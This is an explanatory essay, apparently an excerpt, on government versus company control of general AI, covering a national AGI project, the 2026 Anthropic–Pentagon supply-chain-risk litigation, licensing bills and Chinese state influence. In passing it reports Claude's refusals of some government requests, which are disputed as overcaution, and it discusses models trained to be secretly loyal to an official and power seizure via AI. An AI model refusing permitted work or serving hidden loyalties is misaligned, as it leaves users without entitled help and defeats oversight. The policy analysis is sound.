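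His argument is convincing for today's models. The Pentagon uses commercial AI for intelligence and battle management, and it didn't have to train the models. But the argument assumes that people have to do the last few steps of turning a model into something the military can use. A system that could do most intellectual work might design its own military uses, and then a thief with a copy of the model would have much more than a raw material. Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted access also shows that a customer can't always get what it wants. The Pentagon can reduce that problem by buying from several suppliers, which is far cheaper than developing its own models.

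Aschenbrenner's strongest practical argument is that private companies probably couldn't stop a determined effort by Chinese intelligence to steal a model's weights. He wants the government to vet and monitor the researchers and guard the data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China's Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory in the United States. That may be true, but it is a very strong claim to make about every laboratory.

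Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that the government could instead supply strong security to several companies, or require them to pay for it themselves. A single project would have fewer systems to protect, but it would be a more attractive target, so spies might attack it earlier and harder. The original Manhattan Project had military security, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. A government project with no public users would have one clear advantage, though, because rivals need a model's answers to distil it and would be able to obtain very few.

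People who agree on little else support public control of general AI. Ackerman (2026) considers AI a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with oligarchs in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Aschenbrenner, who describes himself as a big believer in the private sector, argues that constitutions, courts and military law have restrained governments for centuries, while the special governance arrangements at AI companies failed their first test.

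But government control can also mean control by one person. Gibbons sees the same danger in the heads of AI companies, who can release a model that might harm millions of people, and the American president, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement. Some members of Congress have tried to limit the president's power over nuclear weapons, and a project that gave the president similar power over general AI would need limits too.

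Safety is another reason to want a single project. Companies that fear losing to a competitor may cut their testing short, while a single project with a comfortable lead could stop for a few months to fix a problem. Aschenbrenner isn't confident that a government would handle this well, but he thinks start-ups would do worse.

Forethought accepts that one project would probably reduce racing among Western developers, but expects the benefit to be smaller than it looks. Teams within the project could still race each other. Competing companies also have some reasons to be careful, since they look for faults in each other's models and want customers to trust them. If politicians justify the project as a way to beat China, they may find it very hard to pause when a pause matters most. Regulation could slow competing companies without merging them, although Aschenbrenner thinks events would move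 too fast for regulators.

Finally, governments want some things that the market may not provide. European countries are funding their joint laboratory partly to depend less on American and Chinese suppliers. A group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030 (Stanciuc, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year*, 2026). The EU opened its call for the seven gigafactories in July 2026 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026).

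These are reasonable goals, but Europe could meet them without being the first to build general AI. A model a year behind the leaders could still manage a hospital's records or keep working if an American supplier withdrew. The joint laboratory's initial €1 billion would also be far too little to lead. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, a rate that would use up the laboratory's €1 billion in about 11 days.

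### Reasons to leave it to companies

The most obvious objection to a government project is that companies are already paying, so taxpayers would take on a cost that shareholders and lenders now bear. A supporter could answer that private money may not last, and that after a crash government money would add compute that nobody else would buy. That is a good argument for having a plan ready, but not for starting a project during a boom.

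A government would also struggle to hire. Ordinary American civil-service salaries stop at around $200,000 a year, while some AI scientists earn millions. Government purchasing rules cause delays too. In 2019 the Pentagon awarded Microsoft a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, but Amazon challenged the decision in court, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021. A two-year wait for computing power would leave a frontier developer far behind.

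Governments can get around these rules by hiring contractors. The University of California ran Los Alamos for the Manhattan Project, and the chemical company DuPont built and operated the plutonium plant at Hanford. Contractors still run most of the Energy Department's laboratories and can pay more than the civil service. But the contractors with the right people today are the AI companies. The more a government relies on them, the closer its project comes to paying a company to build general AI.

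Yearly budgets are harder to avoid. AI competes for public money with everything else, including wars. NASA's budget began falling before the first Moon landing, while the Vietnam War was becoming more expensive. In 2026 most of the money that the Senate Appropriations Committee rescued from the Pentagon's one-time request was for weapons and missile defence. Zhang reports that Darío Gil, the head of the Genesis Mission, has denied diverting other research funds to it. Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser, complained more generally that the public investment in science "isn't being made", according to FedScoop.

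The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended multiyear contracts to deal with this. Congress can also act quickly when it is frightened enough, which is the best reason not to rule out a national project. Aschenbrenner bases much of his prediction on the spring of 2020, when Congress went within weeks from doing little about Covid to appropriating more than 10% of GDP. A major cyberattack by an AI system, or proof that China had a secret programme, might change Congress's mind just as fast. A new war might do the same if general AI looked likely to win it, but otherwise it would probably take money from the project.

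Merging the companies would also end the competition that produced the current models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can each pursue an idea that the others consider a mistake, but a single management could cancel that idea for all of them. Strategic Computing shows how often government managers change their minds. The Manhattan Project reduced this risk by backing several methods of producing bomb material at once. A national AI project could keep rival teams too, but they would all depend on the same budget and leadership.

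Forethought worries most that a single project would concentrate power. The project would leave fewer outside experts able to recognise and expose misconduct, such as training the model to be secretly loyal to a particular official. It would have no competitor to push it into selling its best systems widely, so everyone else would have much weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government than several companies would. In the worst case, a small group could use it to seize power permanently.

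Forethought suggests reducing the danger by limiting the project to early training and safety tests, and requiring it to share models close to the frontier with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. But the project could ignore these rules once it was powerful enough, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling its models. Forethought's best guess is that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, though it calls the overall question very unclear.

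A company could become just as dominant as a government project. If one developer used AI to improve its own AI much faster than its rivals could, it might end up with the same power and even less accountability. To reduce this risk, Forethought proposes outside oversight and a rule that would make the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with about a tenth as much effective compute as its best model. Both remedies need a government that regulates well, and a government that can't do that would probably not run a national project well either.

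The last objection is that a national project could provoke other countries. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who later became Meta's AI chief, described a form of deterrence that they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. In their account, if one state aggressively tries to dominate through AI, its rivals will try to sabotage the attempt, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. But governments may disagree about whether a new data centre is an attempt at dominance, whereas a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else.

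*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the assumptions behind the military case for a project are also reasons against it. People who want a race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage and that other states understand this. If both assumptions are true, a rival about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack before it loses. Forethought raises the milder possibility that China would merge its own AI projects, try harder to steal American models or blockade Taiwan.

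China could also feel threatened by American companies' data centres, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the form of deterrence they describe already exists. A national project would therefore add to an existing danger. But it would make the government's intentions clear long before the government had a finished system that could deter anyone.

These objections would not stop a badly frightened government, but in ordinary political conditions they make it unlikely that a government will run a project that matches the companies. The best arguments for a project are mostly about having access to general AI, protecting it from theft and having a say in how it is used. As Forethought points out, a government can pursue all three through contracts and partnerships while several companies keep building.

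### Could a government build it in secret?

The United States hid the purpose of the Manhattan Project from most of the roughly 120,000 people who worked on it, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. A similarly secret AI project today would undermine any conclusion drawn from public budgets.

A project at the current frontier would be very hard to hide. A million H100-equivalents would cost nearly half of what the US government spent on intelligence in fiscal year 2024. A utility would have to plan their power supply years ahead, and commercial satellites can photograph the cooling equipment. China could hide the construction and power supply more easily, because the state controls the electricity grid and the press, but American export controls make it harder for China to get enough advanced chips.

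Researchers' absence can also reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, so a similar silence would reveal less now. But journalists, investors and recruiters follow the leading researchers closely and would notice if a few hundred left for jobs they couldn't discuss.

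A smaller project might well escape notice. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would cost about $5 billion and draw about 130 megawatts before cooling, roughly twice the reported demand of the National Security Agency's data centre in Utah. It could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five months. With enough skilled people, a secret laboratory could train a model close to the leading ones of 2025, though it would be well behind the companies by the time it finished.

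A government could hide a frontier project most easily inside a company. An intelligence agency could sign a classified contract for part of a publicly known data centre, and the company's own researchers could train a special model there. Satellites and electricity records would show nothing unusual. The company would still build the model, even if the agency decided when training started and what happened to the model.

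## How governments can direct companies without building AI themselves

The third premise fails if a government takes control of a company that builds general AI, even if the government never trains a model itself. The forecasting study on the US government's role sets a strict standard, under which the government must control training, possess the finished model and be free to use it. Most government powers over companies meet only part of this standard. The table lists these powers roughly from weakest to strongest.

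| Means | Main legal basis in the United States | Control of training | Gets the model | Free use of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying services | Procurement law and the contract | No | A copy or access | As the contract allows |
| Subsidies, land and power permits | Spending laws, ownership of federal land | Can speed it up or delay it | No | No |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Mostly abroad, by withholding chips | No | No |
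| Share ownership | Spending laws, then company law | With enough votes or a special veto | No | No |
| Licensing and government evaluators | Mostly needs new law | Can stop it, if the law covers training | Access for tests | No |
| Defense Production Act | The act itself, from 1950 | Can put government work first | Perhaps | Disputed |
| Nationalisation | An act of Congress, with compensation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

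The order isn't strict, because a government can badly hurt a company just by refusing to buy from it and telling government contractors to do the same, as Anthropic found in 2026.

### The terms Anthropic wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That is at most $100 million a year, or about 0.2% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so the contract alone gave the Pentagon little leverage over the company.

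Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could choose a target and fire without a person making the decision.

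In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended these by arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

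Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implies Anthropic is a danger to national security, while the second implies it is essential.

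In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stressed that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks, but refused the clause. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first time an American company had received that designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

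### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws with similar wording. The older one, section 3252 of the defence code, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, for example to deny its use. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, and did so on 9 March.

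In California, Lin blocked the measures early in the case, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. But she rejected a claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers.

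Much of her reasoning was based on the government's behaviour. The day after the designation, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the case for it, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a new contract. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. It's hard to believe the officials really feared sabotage.

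Lin's ruling didn't end the exclusion, because the designation under the 2018 law still stood. A week later, Michael confirmed that Anthropic remained a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026).

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that second designation by two votes to one (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Cir. 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed.

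Both incidents look less serious in Lin's account. One set of refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The military dispute began when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

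But the majority didn't need to find bad intentions. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes her warning that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

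The two rulings are compatible on the wording of the laws, since "any person" includes people who aren't adversaries. They are much harder to reconcile on the Pentagon's motive. Lin found that the Pentagon was retaliating for Anthropic's speech, while the appeals court found that it acted because the company refused a contract term.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings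 in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are only limited evidence for that forecast.

### Who controls a model after the sale

The Pentagon argued that it couldn't depend on a company that might withdraw its product over "ideological" views about safety (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Anthropic answered that it has no control over a model once the government has installed it on a classified system. Its lawyer told the judges that the government can simply not buy the model if it doesn't meet the government's needs (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

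Anthropic was right that it can't alter the installed copy of Claude, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asks it, and the government did not rebut the evidence for this in California. The two prohibitions were only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. Michael at first told the court that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but a week later he warned only about future versions.

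The appeals court thought that future versions were reason enough to worry. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." A copy of a model that nobody replaces soon falls behind the most advanced systems, and the company decides how to train its replacement.

Control of a privately built model is split between whoever has a copy of the current version and whoever trains the next one. But a government with a copy of a general AI, one that could do most intellectual work, might use it to develop the next version itself, and would then need the company much less.

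The Pentagon met only part of the strict standard in 2026. It had Claude, but it had no say over the model's training and no contractual right to use it however it liked. The designation punished Anthropic but didn't give the Pentagon either of these powers.

Competition helped the Pentagon more than the threats did. Other developers had accepted the "all lawful use" standard, so the Pentagon could get similar models on the terms it wanted. A company can protect its own principles by refusing to sell a government its model, but it can't prevent the use it objects to if a rival will supply a similar one.

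Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026, many times the value of its Pentagon agreement, because the measures also affected its other customers. The company kept growing, but while Judge Lin's orders protected it. A smaller company, or one with a less sympathetic judge, might well have given in.

In June 2026, the White House issued an executive order and a national security memorandum that told agencies to adopt AI faster. Both also rely on the government's power as a customer. A president can use such documents to tell agencies what to buy and which terms to insist on, but not to create a new power to make a developer sell. That power has to come from Congress or the Constitution.

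### Permits, chips and shares

Governments can attach conditions to the land, electricity and money they provide to companies. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres, on condition that developers met security standards and assessed the national security implications of models they built there. Trump revoked the order that July but continued to offer federal sites. Such conditions work best when companies are short of electricity and haven't started building. A company that finds the conditions too strict can build on private land, as most do.

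Export controls give the United States far more power over foreign developers than over its own. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the Commerce Department can require a licence to sell chips abroad, and it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 it also issued a rule covering the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule would have covered Grok 4, which was trained with five times that amount. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, but the rule shows that the government could restrict where an American company sends its model without nationalising the company.

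The US government also raises revenue from export licences. In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for permission to make those sales. But none of this lets officials tell an American developer what to train in the United States.

A government could direct a company by owning shares in it, depending on what powers the shares carry. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 for about $8.9 billion, most of which came from grants that Intel was already due to receive. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A few months earlier, it had obtained a single "golden share" in US Steel as a condition of the company's sale to a Japanese buyer. That share lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad, so it gives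 the government more control over US Steel than the larger stake gives it over Intel. A golden share in an AI developer could include a veto over training runs.

Several foreign states own small stakes in the leading American developers. Sovereign wealth funds from Singapore and Qatar invested in Anthropic in 2025. They will share in the profits, but there is no public evidence that they influence what Anthropic trains.

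### Licences and evaluators

A licensing law lets the state veto the training of a model, its release or both. American developers have mostly given government testers early access to models by agreement, so a developer could in principle withdraw it. The European Union's AI Act goes further and lets the European Commission order a company to restrict or recall a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk. Such an order applies only to the European market, so an American company could comply while continuing to train the model at home.

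Several members of Congress proposed stronger powers in late 2026, though none had become law by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how early the state could intervene:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so the power to block a model would do most of the work.
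- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. A company that used the model only internally might escape the main check.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It comes closest to control over training.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the current trend continues, the compute used in the largest training runs would grow about 11-fold in that time.

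A fourth bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, according to a November 2026 article in Reason magazine. It would let the government stop this work at every company at once.

These bills would let a government prevent a company from building general AI. None of them would give the government the finished model or the right to use it, so a licensed company would still be the builder. Officials who worked inside a developer as evaluators would learn how it trains its models, which would make any later government takeover of the company much easier.

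### Compulsion and nationalisation

The US president can use the Defense Production Act to require companies to accept and prioritise defence orders and to supply information about their industry. In October 2023, Biden issued an executive order that used the information power to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

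Hegseth's threat to Anthropic relied on the government's power to compel supply, and no court has decided whether it would have worked. Under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, a company may refuse an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or if the company doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its two prohibitions were regular terms and that it had never sold a version of Claude without them. The Pentagon could have replied that it already had the model and only wanted to remove the two prohibitions from the contract.

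The Pentagon's reply seems fairly strong for Claude Gov, because the prohibitions on it were purely contractual. The reply would be much weaker if the government wanted Anthropic to train a new model without certain refusals, since the act is better suited to getting more of an existing product than to making unwilling engineers develop a new one.

Only nationalisation clearly meets the whole standard. The United States has done it in wartime. Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in December 1917, using a power Congress had granted the year before, and the government ran them until 1920. Harry Truman tried to seize the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't without authority from Congress. A president who wanted to nationalise an AI developer would probably need a new law, and the Constitution would require the government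 to pay the owners a fair price.

A government that bought Anthropic would have to pay for its compute on top of the purchase price. That compute now costs about $40 billion a year, nearly as much as the Pentagon's entire request for AI infrastructure. The government would have to keep selling to Anthropic's customers or find the money in its budget. It would own the chips and the model weights, but the researchers could resign.

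For these reasons, nationalisation looks unlikely without a war or a similar emergency. A government could get much of the same control by combining lesser powers. For example, it could require companies to get a licence before training models, place evaluators at their offices, and sign contracts guaranteeing it a copy of each new model. The companies would still pay for the chips and employ the staff, sparing the government those costs.

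### China as a test of the categories

China's government uses several of these means at once, which makes Chinese developers harder to classify. A survey of AI projects could reasonably put Z.ai, for example, in nearly every category. Researchers from Tsinghua, a public university, founded it in 2019. Alibaba, Tencent and funds belonging to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in it before it sold shares to the public in Hong Kong. The US Commerce Department restricted exports to it in January 2025, saying that it was helping to modernise the Chinese military.

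High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, paid for the models that made DeepSeek famous, and had bought many of the chips before the United States restricted their export. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are listed companies that pay for AI mainly with income from their ordinary business, much as Google does.

State money reaches companies mostly through government guidance funds, which invest public money in favoured industries, often alongside private investors. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) estimates that government venture funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023. That averages about $19 million per firm and $7.7 billion a year. In February 2025, Alibaba alone promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, which is more than twice the government funds' average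 per year.

The guidance funds' average is a poor estimate for recent years because investment varied over the period. The total may also overstate support for frontier models, since it covers a very broad group of firms, including makers of facial recognition and industrial software, and few of them were trying to build general AI. It leaves out cheap electricity, bank loans and government purchases, so it may understate state support for AI as a whole.

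Bank of America forecast in June 2025 that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach up to $98 billion that year, including about $56 billion from the government and $24 billion from the large internet companies. If that was right, the Chinese government outspent those companies by more than two to one, whereas in the United States companies spend more than the government.

That is one bank's forecast, however, and much of the public money went into local data centres, many of which reportedly stood almost idle. Company spending also seems to have grown quickly since. TrendForce's figures for 2026 group ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu with Oracle. Even if Oracle accounted for half the total, the four Chinese companies would together spend about $100 billion. The balance between company and state money in China is therefore uncertain, but companies decide how to use most of the chips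 behind the leading Chinese models.

The Beijing Academy of AI is a better example of a state-backed attempt to build large models. The science ministry and Beijing's city government, along with universities and companies, supported its founding in 2018. In 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. For a short time, this was described as the world's largest language model, but it used only some of its parameters for each piece of text, so it needed much less compute than its size suggests.

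The academy didn't keep the lead. Several people who worked on Wu Dao became leading figures at Z.ai and Moonshot, and companies now make China's strongest models. The academy's main contribution may have been to train people whom companies later hired, as universities do elsewhere.

Links with the military are also common, but they are mostly purchases. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of CSET examined 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, about three-quarters were newer suppliers with no declared state ownership. The public notices leave out secret work, and a contract for a drone component reveals little about who would control general AI.

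The Chinese state's legal and political power over companies probably matters more than its money. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of generative AI to the public. A state-backed investor holds 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and appoints one of its directors. In 2025 regulators told large companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips, a more direct intervention in domestic developers' computing power than any American government has attempted.

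Chinese developers are still companies by the strict standard, since none of this shows that officials decide when DeepSeek or Alibaba starts a training run. But it would be much harder for a Chinese company than for Anthropic to refuse its government publicly and then sue it, so the difference between building a model and controlling it matters more in China. If a Chinese company built general AI, the government could probably take control within days.

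### What companies hold over governments

Governments also depend on the companies they direct. Trump called Anthropic a danger to American lives but let the Pentagon keep using Claude for up to six months, because it could not replace the model immediately. Officials then sought access to Mythos while the government's lawyers were defending the designation.

A company that runs a model on its own machines has more power over a government than one that delivers a copy of the model. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of the Israeli military after finding evidence that supported reports of mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft could do this because the services ran in its own data centres, whereas Anthropic couldn't have disabled Claude on a classified Pentagon system. A government that worries about being cut off therefore has a good reason to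 own some computing power, even if it never trains a frontier model.

Governments also need expertise from the companies they want to direct. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including OpenAI's product chief and Meta's technology chief. Such appointments bring in knowledge that the army lacks, but they also give suppliers' managers a voice in the institution that buys from their companies. Licensing raises the same problem, because most people who understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them work for developers or used to. Government evaluators also depend on the companies for access to models and information.

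Companies also try to influence the laws. Investors and executives, including OpenAI's Greg Brockman, backed a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours regulation. In November 2026 Amodei published an outline for a law that would include government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company would use the rules to protect itself from competitors. Sacks may have a point even if Amodei is sincere, because a large developer can afford compliance costs that a new one can't.

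For now, competition limits the companies' power over governments. Hegseth could truthfully tell Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". If a single company had general AI and its rivals were a year behind, a defence secretary could not threaten to switch vendors, and would have to accept the company's terms or use one of the stronger powers against it.
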